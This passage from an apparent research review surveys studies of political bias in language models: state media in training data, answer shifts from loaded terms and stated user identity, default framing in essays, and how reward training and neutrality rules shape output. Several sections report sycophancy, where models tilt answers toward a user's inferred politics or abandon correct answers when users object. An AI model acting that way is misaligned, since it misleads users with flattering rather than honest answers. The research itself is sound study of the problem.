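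Post-training makes these results hard to interpret, as a comparison of Chinese and American models shows. Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 gave more favourable answers about China than GPT-4o on 99 per cent of their questions, in English as well as Chinese. Both models were asked in the same language, so the language of the question cannot explain the gap. The gap could come from different training text, from restrictions that the developer added later, or from both.

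*Do language models favor their home countries?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, describes evidence for both explanations. DeepSeek's model rated Xi Jinping more highly than three Western models did, and rated him higher still in simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. Yet it rated the French president, Emmanuel Macron, above Xi, and gave Taiwan and Japan its highest ratings, which suggests that Western views in its training text also influenced its ratings. When it rated Xi, its written reasoning often mentioned avoiding "sensitive topics" such as Taiwan and Xinjiang, but its final answers did not mention them. This points to restrictions added after pretraining.

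### Press freedom in 37 countries

If state media is responsible for the difference between languages, the same difference should appear in other countries where the government controls the press. Waight and colleagues tested this in 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the world's speakers of their national language. This excludes languages such as Spanish and Arabic, in which many governments and independent outlets contribute to the same body of text. Two GPT models and two Claude models answered 4,941 questions about these countries' governments, institutions and leaders, in English and in each country's national language.

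In countries with less press freedom, such as Turkmenistan and Vietnam, the models' answers were more favourable to the authorities in the national language than in English. In the freest countries, such as Norway and Sweden, the answers were similar in both languages or slightly more critical in the national language. The result was much the same when the researchers used other measures of media freedom, and it mostly held when they compared the national language with Spanish or Chinese instead of English.

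Waight and colleagues tested whether models are more positive in some languages whatever the subject by using the same languages to ask about the United States and China. The link with press freedom generally disappeared, although the languages of less free countries produced somewhat more favourable answers about China. The pattern is still a correlation, and countries with little press freedom may differ in other ways that affect the text, such as how much people write online or how willing they are to criticise the government under their own names.

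The models in these tests dated from 2023 and 2024, so the researchers repeated several of the studies when the paper came out. Messing, one of the authors, reported a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and how much more favourable the national-language answers were, this time across 38 countries. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* presents the same pattern for GPT-5.5. Every newer model also gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The newer models completed official phrases much more often than the older ones, as Messing had expected because they are larger. Improvements in capability and safety training had not removed the difference between languages.

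Waight and colleagues do not consider any one of their studies decisive. The experiment shows that scripted news can change a model, the searches show that official wording is in a public corpus and probably in commercial ones, and the audits show the differences that such text would produce. No one has trained a commercial model with and without state media to confirm the cause, but the researchers argue that state media in the training data best explains the combined results. They also warn that governments and other powerful institutions now have more reason to publish text in the hope of influencing future models.

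The collection of state-coordinated media includes some of the articles that the government scripted or selected, but it doesn't capture the effects of censorship, which removes criticism from the web before any crawler can collect it. The experiment therefore tests only the effect of adding official text. To measure the effect of censorship, researchers would need the text that people deleted or never wrote. Developers could make a system translate every question into English before answering, but this would hide the difference between languages without removing the state's influence from the training data.

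## How the user's choice of term changes the answer

Two people may ask a chatbot about the same policy in the same language but use different words. To test whether the wording affects the answer, researchers write two versions of a prompt that differ only in the disputed terms and compare the model's responses, which they can do without access to the training data.

Patel and Pavlick (2021), in *Was it "said" or was it "claimed"?*, ran an early test of this kind. They collected 11,735 pairs of sentences from Wikipedia's editing history, each showing a sentence before and after an editor made loaded wording more neutral. In one pair, George W. Bush either "claimed" or "said" that an anti-terrorism law had led to charges against more than 400 suspects. Four sizes of GPT-2, and later the much larger GPT-3, continued each sentence three times.

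The loaded sentences led to more emotional text, both positive and negative. A classifier rated 46 per cent of GPT-3's continuations of loaded sentences as negative and 23 per cent as positive, compared with 30 and 16 per cent for neutral sentences. The broad topics stayed the same, and the change of wording affected the output of even the smallest GPT-2 model.

GPT-2 had no post-training, and its prompts came from an encyclopedia rather than from a user with an opinion, so pretraining alone can make a model sensitive to a loaded word. But many of the edits concerned doubt or emphasis more than party politics, and Patel and Pavlick did not measure which side of an issue the generated text supported.

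### The same question in opposing terms

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested political terms directly by writing matched pairs of questions that ask about the same policy in the vocabulary of opposing sides. In one pair, a question asks whether Britain should give military assistance to "the Ukrainian government in response to Russia's unprovoked invasion", and the other asks the same about "the Kiev regime in response to Russia's special military operation". A language model suggested the rival terms, and the researchers reviewed them.

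The questions covered ten topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. Six topics appeared in all three countries: climate change, immigration, LGBT+ rights, healthcare, and the wars in Gaza and Ukraine. Abortion appeared in the American and Australian sets, gun control only in the American one, Brexit only in the British one and Indigenous rights only in the Australian one. Each of the 23 combinations of topic and country had five pairs per answer format.

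Ten models each answered every question five times. Seven were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and three were closed models, which people can use only through the developer. None of the closed models was its developer's most capable.

In the multiple-choice format, the models rated their agreement with a statement on a five-point scale. In the open-text format, they answered a question in at most 50 words. Three language models then scored the stance of each answer on the same scale, with no information about which model or version of the question had produced it. Each answer's final score was the median of the three. On a sample of 200 answers, these final scores correlated at 0.85 with the median scores from three human raters, all members of the research team.

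For each topic, the researchers called one position the "pro" side, such as support for aid to Ukraine, and assigned it the high end of the scale. They measured the effect of the terms as the average score with pro-side wording minus the average score with anti-side wording. This difference would be zero if the wording had no effect.

### How far the answers moved

In both formats, all ten models moved towards the side whose terms the question used. The table shows the size of the shift in points and the results of a second experiment on loaded premises.

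| Model | Terms, multiple choice | Terms, open text | Premises, multiple choice | Premises, open text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.55 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 1.69 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.28 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 1.55 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.27 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 1.82 |
| Command A | 1.19 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 1.81 |
| Mistral Large | 1.01 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 2.21 |
| Falcon 3 10B | 0.91 | 0.72 | 1.06 | 1.69 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 0.51 | 0.27 | 1.26 | 1.02 |
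| GPT-6 Luna (closed) | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (closed) | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (closed) | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 1.79 |

Across all models and both formats, changing the terms shifted the answers by an average of 0.74 points. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also counted reversals, in which the two answers in a pair fell on opposite sides of the neutral midpoint. Open-weight models reversed in 16.9 per cent of pairs and closed models in 4.2 per cent. Both groups reversed more often in multiple choice (24.0 and 7.3 per cent) than in open text (9.8 and 1.2 per cent).

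Some models contradicted themselves even when the prompt stayed the same, so chance could explain a few reversals. But chance would produce reversals in both directions, and in open text no more than 1 per cent of pairs reversed against the direction of the wording.

The reversal rate is still a less reliable measure than the average shift. In open text, the rate for open-weight models ranged from 7.8 to 20.5 per cent depending on which judge scored the answers. The rate also depends on a model's starting score, because a fall from 3.5 to 2.5 counts as a reversal but an equal fall from 5 to 4 does not. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna reversed in 20.9 per cent of multiple-choice pairs, close to the open-weight average, while the other two reversed in at most 0.9 per cent.

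Averaged over both formats, the effect ranged from 0.28 points for immigration to 1.10 for Gaza, with Ukraine at 0.86 and gun control at 1.01. It may be smallest for immigration because so many writers have used "illegal immigrant" that the phrase reveals little about their views. But the pairs of terms also differ in strength. "Unprovoked invasion" and "special military operation" give conflicting accounts of what happened, which is a bigger difference than the one between "illegal" and "undocumented". Without a measure of how loaded each pair is, the ranking cannot show which topics models are most easily swayed on. The effect was almost the same in all three countries on the six topics they shared.

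### Loaded premises

The second experiment included a disputed claim in the prompt as a premise. One claim was that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits, and another was that immigration lowers wages and takes American jobs. These premises shifted the answers by 1.14 points on average, more than the terms did.

The larger average effect of premises comes entirely from the open-text format, where premises shifted the answers by 1.55 points and terms by 0.55. In multiple choice, premises shifted the answers less than terms did, by 0.73 points compared with 0.92.

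The open-text questions made a large effect likely. One asked, "How does immigration depress wages and take jobs from American workers?" A model that answers the question will list ways in which it does, and a judge will probably score the answer as opposed to immigration. Such an answer shows that the model accepted the premise, but not that it would recommend a different policy. The multiple-choice version is also weak because its opposing statements are separate claims, so a model can agree with both and still be scored as having shifted. Open-weight models on average agreed with both sets of statements in about a fifth of the topic and country combinations, and these cases accounted for 38 per cent of their measured effect.

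Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also asked most of the models questions from national election surveys, which avoid partisan wording. Compared with those answers, pro-side prompts raised the score by 0.74 points and anti-side prompts lowered it by only 0.23. These figures combine the effects of terms and premises. The difference could mean that models are easier to push toward the pro side. It could also arise because the survey questions asked about different aspects of each topic instead of being neutral versions of the matched pairs. That alone could have lowered the survey scores and made the pro-side shift look larger.

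### Why the wording might matter

One reason "Kiev regime" might lower a model's support for aid to Ukraine is that the model may have learned from its corpus to associate the phrase with writers who mostly oppose such aid.

Alternatively, the model may be responding to a presupposition, something a phrase takes for granted. "Unprovoked invasion" presupposes that Russia attacked without provocation, and anyone who accepts this has a stronger reason to support Ukraine.

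The remaining possibility is accommodation, in which the model infers the user's views from the wording and adjusts its answer to suit them. Researchers call the general tendency to agree with users sycophancy.

All three explanations predict that answers will move towards the side whose terms the question uses, and more than one may be correct. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because each matched pair changes the associations, the presuppositions and the clues about the user at the same time.

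### When only the asker changes

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested accommodation without contested terms. They kept each question and its answer options the same, but in some prompts they added a sentence in which the asker claimed an identity, such as "conservative Republican". They gave the prompts to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

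The main test used 500 survey questions that divide Democrats and Republicans. When the asker gave no identity, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70 to 77 per cent of the questions. When the asker identified as a conservative Republican, that share fell by 28 to 62 points, to between 14 and 43 per cent. When the asker identified as a progressive Democrat, it rose only to between 85 and 93 per cent. The conservative shift was eight times as large, measured by how far the answers moved relative to those of each party's supporters. Claiming to be a university researcher made little difference, so not just any introduction produced the effect.

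Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the shift was lopsided because the models' usual answers already suit a liberal asker. For the 30 most partisan questions, they asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear. The models chose the answer more typical of Democrats 75 per cent of the time when they had no information about the asker, 87 per cent for a progressive and 19 per cent for a conservative. When the models were asked who was likely to be asking, 94 per cent of their replies described a researcher, pollster or academic. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge, though, that what a model reports about an asker's wishes may not be what determines its answer.

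The models might instead have treated the introduction as an instruction to answer like a conservative Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel think this cannot be the whole explanation, partly because the models that leaned furthest left also shifted the most to the right, with a correlation of 0.80. This evidence is weak because, with only six models, that correlation falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Imitation could also produce the same pattern. If every model imitated the same kind of conservative, those that started further left would have further to move.

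Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also tested the effect of the user's identity by placing short biographies before the survey questions. The gap between answers to liberal and conservative users ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6. The user's race, gender, age and education had much less effect. In six of the eight models with enough data, calling the user liberal moved the answers further from those given to an ideologically neutral user than calling the user conservative did. This is the opposite of the imbalance that Törnberg and Schimmel found, which may therefore depend on the questions, the models or how the asker states an identity.

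Qwen 3.6 had the widest gap between liberal and conservative users, but the smallest response to terms of any open-weight model. This suggests that terms don't work mainly by revealing the user's politics. If they did, the models that adapt most to a stated ideology should also respond most to terms.

Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, found a similar split between two other kinds of clue. They asked 13 models to comment on short news items that contained evidence for both sides of a policy question. The prompts included the user's political group, the user's opinion, or both. A model that shifted a lot in response to the user's opinion did not necessarily shift much in response to the user's group. When a prompt included both, the shift was generally smaller than the sum of the two separate shifts. A model's response to stated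 identities is therefore a poor guide to how it will respond to a contested term, which states neither an identity nor an opinion.

### Loaded words in fact-checking

The effect of wording may also depend on the task. In *PolBiX*, Jakob, Harbecke and colleagues (2025) asked six models whether German claims were true or false. They took 930 claims from news articles, tweets and fact-checks and replaced one word in each with a politically charged alternative. Some replacements were euphemisms and others were harsher, such as "Dreckschleudern" (literally "dirt slingers") for coal power stations. Two annotators checked that each pair still stated the same fact. Five annotators then judged whether the new word moved the claim to the left or right and whether it was judgmental (expressed an opinion).

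The political direction of the change usually had no detectable effect. The effect was statistically significant for only three of the six models, only under some conditions, and not always in the same direction. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, favoured left-leaning wording on social issues and right-leaning wording on economic ones.

Judgmental words had a much more consistent effect. With a simple prompt, swapping in a judgmental word lowered the odds that a model would answer "true" by 46 to 87 per cent, after adjusting for factors such as the model's rating of the original claim. Telling the models to be objective did not remove the effect. In Llama 3.3, this instruction also replaced an overall preference for left-leaning wording with a preference for right-leaning wording on economic claims.

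The null result on political direction does not rule out a small bias. The annotators often disagreed about the direction of a change, and most of them leaned left. GPT-4o mini also suggested many of the word pairs. Errors in the labels would make a real political effect harder to detect.

The effect of judgmental words may not be political. Jakob and colleagues suggest that emotional language is rarer in reliable factual writing, so models may have learned to associate it with falsehood. They also point out that changing a word is more likely to make a true sentence false than a false sentence true. Loaded wording did not simply make the models agree with the claim that contained it. A term that shifts a model's answers about a policy may not have the same effect on its answers about facts.

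### Comparing a model before and after post-training

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues note that researchers looking for the source of the effect would need to put the same questions to a base model and the assistant made from it, or to copies saved at each stage of training. If the choice of term changed the assistant's answers but not the base model's, associations from pretraining could not fully explain the effect. If it changed both models' answers equally, post-training would not be needed to explain the effect.

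However, finding the effect in a base model would not rule out accommodation. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three families of open models in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. In one test, a user described their background and beliefs, then asked the model to choose between two views on politics, philosophy or language research. The base models sided with the user about 72 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would be neutral. The final models did so 92 to 94 per cent of the time. The stage that added the most sycophancy differed between families, but it was never training on preference judgements.

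The distinction between association and accommodation is also less clear in a base model, which has no user and simply continues a text. A conservative's self-description and a phrase that mostly conservatives use are both evidence of how the text will continue.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) used factual multiple-choice questions to separate two kinds of sycophancy. When the prompt included a claim such as "I think the answer is B", every base model shifted towards that answer, and a professor's claim had more influence than one from an unreliable source. The second kind, abandoning a correct answer because the user objected, was largely absent from base models but appeared in every post-trained model. A contested term in a question is more like a claim in the prompt than an objection, so it would probably affect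 a base model's answer.

Yao and colleagues also show why counting changed answers can mislead. Whether an answer changes depends on how strongly the prompt influences the model and how strongly the model favoured its original answer. Post-training tends to strengthen that initial preference, so an assistant could change its answer less often than its base model even if the terms influenced both equally. A fair comparison would also measure changes in the probability of each answer.

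To test for accommodation, researchers could tell the model the user's politics and then swap the terms. If the terms matter only as clues to the user's views, swapping them should no longer change the answer. If the answer still changed, associations or presuppositions would be more likely causes. Pairs such as "estate tax" and "death tax" would help to distinguish those two causes, because both terms presuppose nearly the same facts. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues varied terms and user biographies, but only in separate experiments.

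## What chatbots say by default and how post-training shapes it

A request for a blog post about immigration contains no partisan term and no statement to accept or reject, so the labels, arguments and emphasis in the chatbot's reply are its defaults. Questionnaires reveal little about these defaults because the questions already supply the wording, and a multiple-choice format usually rules out an answer that presents both sides. Researchers therefore also audit free text by asking models for headlines, essays or advice and analysing the output.

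### What is said and how it is said

In *Measuring Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Bang, Chen and colleagues (2024) separated the stance of a model's text from its framing. Eleven open-weight models wrote 1,000 news headlines on each of 14 topics. To find a model's stance on a topic, the researchers also had it write headlines for each side, then used a program to measure which set its default headlines resembled more. They divided framing into content and style. Content meant the people, places and institutions a headline mentioned, and which of 15 broad categories it used, the same categories Card and colleagues' annotators used. Style meant whether the headline was positive or negative about the people, places and institutions it mentioned.

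The models took a side in 98 of the 110 model-topic combinations for which the researchers measured stance. They mostly leaned liberal, for example on gun control and same-sex marriage. On reproductive rights, however, five models leaned towards supporters, five towards opponents, and one was neutral. The larger of two Llama 2 chatbots supported same-sex marriage but opposed immigration. Models with the same stance could also emphasise different things. The smaller Llama 2 chatbot also supported same-sex marriage, but it wrote about legalisation in 15 per cent of its headlines on the subject, compared with 32 per cent for the larger one.

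The scores are hard to compare between models because each model supplied its own partisan headlines as the standard. The style measure also captures only part of a contested term's effect. It might miss a switch from "undocumented" to "illegal" if the headline's tone stayed the same.

### Essays, blogs and poems

In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 templates for writing requests, such as "write a blog about", from records of people's real conversations with chatbots. They combined every issue with 1,000 of the templates and gave each resulting prompt to eight models five times. One of the eight, Llama 3.1 70B, sorted all the responses into five categories, from entirely positive about the issue to entirely negative, with a separate label for refusals.

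Every model was consistent on at least 70 per cent of the issues, meaning that at least half of its responses on each of those issues fell into a single category. GPT-4o-mini was consistent on 180 issues, staying neutral on 69 and taking a side on 111. Some of those sides are uncontroversial, such as opposing domestic violence. But the model also consistently favoured gender-inclusive language and lower carbon emissions, on which Americans are divided, though it stayed neutral on the ethics of abortion.

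The eight models were also very similar to one another. On a measure of difference that runs from 0 to 1, no two models averaged more than 0.02 apart. The largest differences were on Chinese politics, where Qwen, a Chinese model, was less critical of the government than the others.

For 20 of the issues, Röttger and colleagues compared the models with American visitors to a website where people vote on political questions. They scored each group from −1, if everyone was opposed, to 1, if everyone was in favour. On average, the models' scores differed from Democrats' by about 0.3 and from Republicans' by about 0.8. On 10 issues, the models were further from 0 than either party. Democrats were almost evenly divided on the death penalty, at −0.04, while the models scored about −0.5. The models therefore exaggerated the Democrats' position. This does not show that they exaggerated their training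 data, which may contain more opposition to the death penalty than Democratic voters express.

The wording of the issues may explain some of the results. The researchers treated "helping the homeless" and "the reduction of carbon emissions" as neutral, but both phrases describe a policy by its benefit. Almost anyone asked for a poem about helping the homeless would write something positive. A prompt about "spending on homeless shelters" might have produced a different default.

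Users could usually override the defaults. GPT-4o-mini wrote consistently positive text about 167 of the 212 issues when the prompt called them good, and consistently negative text about 197 when the prompt called them bad. However, it often added an unrequested point for the other side. The more positive its default on an issue, the less often it wrote an entirely negative text on request.

### Chatbots and the language of Congress

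None of these measures counts partisan phrases, but *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025), a report from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, does so by adapting the method Gentzkow and Shapiro used on newspapers. Rozado compiled 1,000 two-word terms typical of each party in Congress, then had language models write thousands of policy recommendations and comments on public figures. The text from every standard chatbot was closer to the Democrats' use of these terms than to the Republicans'. Base models leaned the same way, but much less. As a check, Rozado applied the term lists to a million articles from 48 news outlets, and the results correlated at 0.80 with the outlets' political ratings.

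But the lists include subjects as well as rival labels. "Gun violence" and "minimum wage" are among the Democratic terms, and "southern border" and "national defense" are among the Republican ones. A chatbot that wrote more about wages than about the border would look Democratic whatever labels it used. Rozado also suggests that the Democratic terms may be more common in everyday English. Results for two experimental models fit this explanation. The one Rozado trained on left-leaning text used far more Democratic terms than Republican ones, while the one trained on right-leaning text used only slightly more Republican terms. The method is therefore better at ranking models than at showing where neutral text would fall.

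### What readers notice

Another approach is to ask readers. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which Sean Westwood, Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer showed more than 10,000 Americans answers to 30 political questions from 24 models. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw it in those of seven. Conservative hostility to chatbots cannot explain the Democrats' perceptions.

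OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. xAI's models came second, although the company promotes them as unbiased. In one answer that readers considered left-leaning, an Alibaba model argued for abolishing the death penalty because it gives people no second chance. Part of the answer's framing was its omission of victims' families and of whether executions deter crime. When the researchers told models to be neutral, readers found the answers less biased and of higher quality.

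The largest study of newer models is *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, by Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026). They took 200 questions on 20 divisive issues from Reddit posts, some neutral and others politically charged, and collected default answers from five models. They also had GPT-5.4 write an answer for each side and a balanced answer with a paragraph for each side. The 7,434 American participants stated their position on an issue, then rated an answer without knowing which model had written it. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

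| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Gemini default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, writing for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, writing for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Four of the five defaults pleased liberals more than conservatives, though the gaps were much smaller than for deliberately one-sided answers. On school vouchers and on whether the constitution should protect hate speech, however, most of the defaults pleased conservatives more. Grok's average gap was tiny, but its gaps on some issues were larger. Its answers on abortion and affirmative action pleased liberals more, while its answers on deportation and taxing the wealthy pleased conservatives more.

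### Defaults in a Swedish election

Most audits of default text concern American politics. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method of Röttger and colleagues to the Swedish election of September 2026. Six models wrote in Swedish on 107 policy proposals, using 77 templates. All six were numerically closest to the Social Democrats, the main centre-left party, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Grok was almost exactly as close to the centre-right Moderates.

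The chatbots' default answers often supported right-wing proposals. On a scale from −2 to 2, the five models other than Grok averaged 0.68 on allowing the deportation of people with dual citizenship and 0.54 on banning burqas and niqabs in public. Grok scored 1.55 and 1.36.

The wording of the prompts probably explains part of this. One of the supposedly neutral prompts asked for an essay "on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which invites arguments in favour. No model opposed any proposal in half or more of its responses to the neutral prompts. The five models averaged 0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and 0.79 on repealing Sweden's gender recognition law, although these proposals point in opposite political directions. A positive score may therefore show only that a model will argue for whatever the prompt proposes. The wording cannot fully explain Grok's results, since Grok opposed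 a third legal gender, at −0.46, and strongly supported the repeal, at 1.92. Bruinsma and colleagues had not finished checking their automatic classifier against human judgements when they published these results.

### How rewards change the mix of frames

In the first stage of post-training, the model learns to predict example answers word by word, as in pretraining, so frames that are common in the examples become more likely in its output. To use preference judgements, developers usually train a separate network, called a reward model, to give higher scores to the answers raters prefer. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, while penalising it for moving too far from an earlier version of itself, usually the one trained on the example answers rather than the base model.

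Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the formula for the best possible result of this training:

new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

Here exp is the exponential function, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The larger β is, the less the rewards move the model from its starting point.

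Suppose a model frames illegal immigration as lawbreaking in 60 per cent of its answers and as lacking papers in 40 per cent, and all answers with the same frame receive the same reward. If reward/β is higher by 1 for the lawbreaking frame, its weight becomes 0.6 × 2.718 = 1.63, while the other's stays at 0.4. The lawbreaking frame's share is then 1.63/2.03, or 80 per cent. If reward/β is instead higher by 1 for the missing-papers frame, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4 × 2.718 = 1.09, and the lawbreaking frame's share falls to 36 per cent.

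| Advantage of the lawbreaking frame in reward/β | Lawbreaking / missing papers |
|---|---|
| 2 | 92/8 |
| 1 | 80/20 |
| 0 | 60/40 |
| −1 | 36/64 |
| −2 | 17/83 |

Preference training can reverse which of two frames a model is more likely to use, whereas lowering the temperature does not change which of two words is more likely. If a model's answers mostly use the frame that is less common in its training corpus, it may have learned this from its raters' preferences.

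Small preferences among raters can have large effects on a model's answers. In the standard model of how people choose between two answers, raters pick the higher-reward answer with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the difference in reward. If β is 0.1, a difference of 0.1 turns a 60/40 split between two frames into 80/20, even though raters would choose the favoured frame only 52.5 per cent of the time. If they chose it 60 per cent of the time, the formula would give that frame about 99 per cent of the answers. Real training may stop short of this ideal result, but it could still produce a political bias without anyone intending it.

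The same process can suppress an extreme frame. If 3 per cent of the model's answers call migrants invaders, and reward/β is 3 lower for those answers than for all others, their share falls to about 0.15 per cent, though the formula never reduces it to zero.

Rafailov and colleagues also showed how to skip the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model directly on the preferred and rejected answers and is designed to produce the same result.

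### One model before and after post-training

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared how the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model whose developers used this method, continued the same 84 openings. The base model's continuations were often partisan, but did not always favour the same side. It continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and it called abortion access "a right, not a privilege". The assistant described the Medicare proposal and summarised arguments about abortion. When the opening mentioned the Heritage Foundation, the base model continued in the organisation's own voice, while the assistant introduced it as a conservative think tank and listed its positions.

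Tam also examined the models' internal numbers. Earlier work had used tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the assistant's internal numbers that separates Republican from Democratic text. Along this direction, the scores for the 84 openings spanned 1.75 in the base model and only 0.40 in the assistant. Tam concludes that post-training left the partisan structure in place but disconnected it from the output, so clues about a user's party might restore the connection. Tam acknowledges that the comparison is weakened because the direction came from the assistant and may not mean the same thing in the base model.

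According to Tam, the assistant's text was neutral for all 84 openings, including the political ones. But when Röttger and colleagues asked the same assistant for essays, blogs and other pieces, it consistently took a side on 100 of their 212 issues. The type of text could explain the difference, since a point of view fits an essay or a song better than the opening of a factual sentence. A model that looks neutral in one format may therefore have a strong default in another.

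### Where the lean comes from

The evidence on base models is mixed. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found that base models scored close to neutral on political statements, while the assistants made from them had moved left. The base models Rozado tested also scored near the centre on political questionnaires, but they leaned slightly left in all three tests that used free text. Base models often answer questions incoherently, and random answers tend to produce a score near the middle, so a central score on a questionnaire is weak evidence that a base model has no lean.

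Ceron and colleagues found that the base model of OLMo 3, like that of OLMo 2, already leaned the same way as the assistants made from it. The correlation between the model's stances and those in its training data rose only from 0.91 for the base model to 0.96 after training on example answers. In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) had models play people in political dilemmas, such as a dispute over a union, and scored the values they expressed from −100 for fully conservative to 100 for fully liberal. The base version of Qwen scored 25.7 and the assistant version 26.1. Seven of the eight models tested leaned left on this scale, but a deliberately balanced answer also scored 15.5, so zero is not neutral.

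Example answers could strengthen a model's existing lean. The post-training data that Ceron and colleagues examined skewed further left than the pretraining data. But attempts to link post-training data to model behaviour have had mixed results. Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between models' views on Supreme Court cases and their post-training data. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reports that further training changed models' scores, but that whether the training text was political made no consistent difference. Learning to follow instructions may itself change how a model answers a questionnaire. The effect need not be leftward. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) found that training on instructions reversed some models' bias on particular questions, and that most of the models had no consistent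 liberal or conservative lean.

Reward models may be another source of political slant. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested three public reward models on 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements about the same topics. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. Training a language model with such rewards would tend to make its output more left-leaning, even if it started with an even mix.

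The researchers then tried to remove subjective taste from the training. They built new reward models from three sizes of Pythia and trained them to score true statements above false ones, using four sets of facts with the small amount of political content they found removed. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and fact set, the models still scored left-leaning statements higher, and the larger models usually leaned further left. The lean was especially strong on labour unions, but on taxes and the death penalty the models scored right-leaning statements higher.

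It is not clear why training on facts would have this effect. False statements might share a style with right-leaning ones, such as more negative words. To test this, Fulay and colleagues trained a simple program that uses only short runs of words. It reproduced the bias on only one of the four datasets. The political statements could also have caused the bias, because GPT-3.5 wrote them and may have made one side's sound more reasonable.

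*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so the reward model may keep some of the language model's associations. The researchers had ten reward models score every possible one-word answer to a request for "the greatest thing ever". Models built from Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and models built from Gemma to words about love and relationships. The Llama and Gemma language models already differed in the same way before developers turned them into reward models.

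Christian and colleagues then trained new reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same preference data. The gap narrowed early in training but remained after about 77,000 comparisons, and closing most of it took roughly 100,000. Another team's reward models still had a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because the method was designed to preserve more of the original model. Pretraining can therefore influence post-training through both the model that developers are training and the reward model that scores its answers.

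This might explain what Fulay and colleagues found. Pythia was trained on the Pile, in which left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones, and further training on a few thousand facts may have left that influence in place. But Christian and colleagues measured general values, not support for parties or policies, so nobody has shown that political lean passes into reward models in the same way. To test this, researchers would need to train reward models on identical preferences, starting from language models pretrained on different political text.

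### What companies and the US government ask for

In guidance from November 2025, Anthropic said that Claude should use neutral rather than politically loaded terms where possible, represent several perspectives where there is no factual or moral consensus, and make the best case for most viewpoints on request. The rule on terms would favour "estate tax" over "death tax", but it gives no way to choose when each side considers its own label the neutral one.

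OpenAI's test for political bias, published in October 2025, focuses more on how a model responds to a user's language. It marks a model down for amplifying a charged question, dismissing the user's viewpoint, presenting political opinions as its own, covering only one side or refusing without good reason. OpenAI's broader guidance can also affect political text. Röttger and colleagues suggest that models may support same-sex marriage because of an instruction to "encourage fairness and kindness" that was not meant to favour any party.

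Other companies put more weight on treating political views evenly. In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, Hagendorff (2025) quotes Meta's aim that Llama should "articulate both sides of a contentious issue". Khetan and Khetan quote an xAI instruction that lets Grok ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer and look for a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" instead.

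The US government set its own standard in July 2025 with an executive order on the language models that federal agencies buy. The order requires models to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and tells developers not to intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Its title, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, contains a contested term, "woke". The White House budget office issued guidance on applying the order in December 2025.

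Hall, who worked on the study Harrison describes, objected in *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration had not explained how to define or measure ideological bias, or how to avoid censorship. According to Stray and colleagues, companies had responded to the order by 2026 by tuning their models against neutrality tests, but these tests came with few details of their methods and no rigorous definitions of "balance", "bias" or "neutral". A rule about a developer's intentions would also leave out much of the problem, since a skew can come from the corpus or from slight preferences among raters.

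### Balance, accuracy or approval

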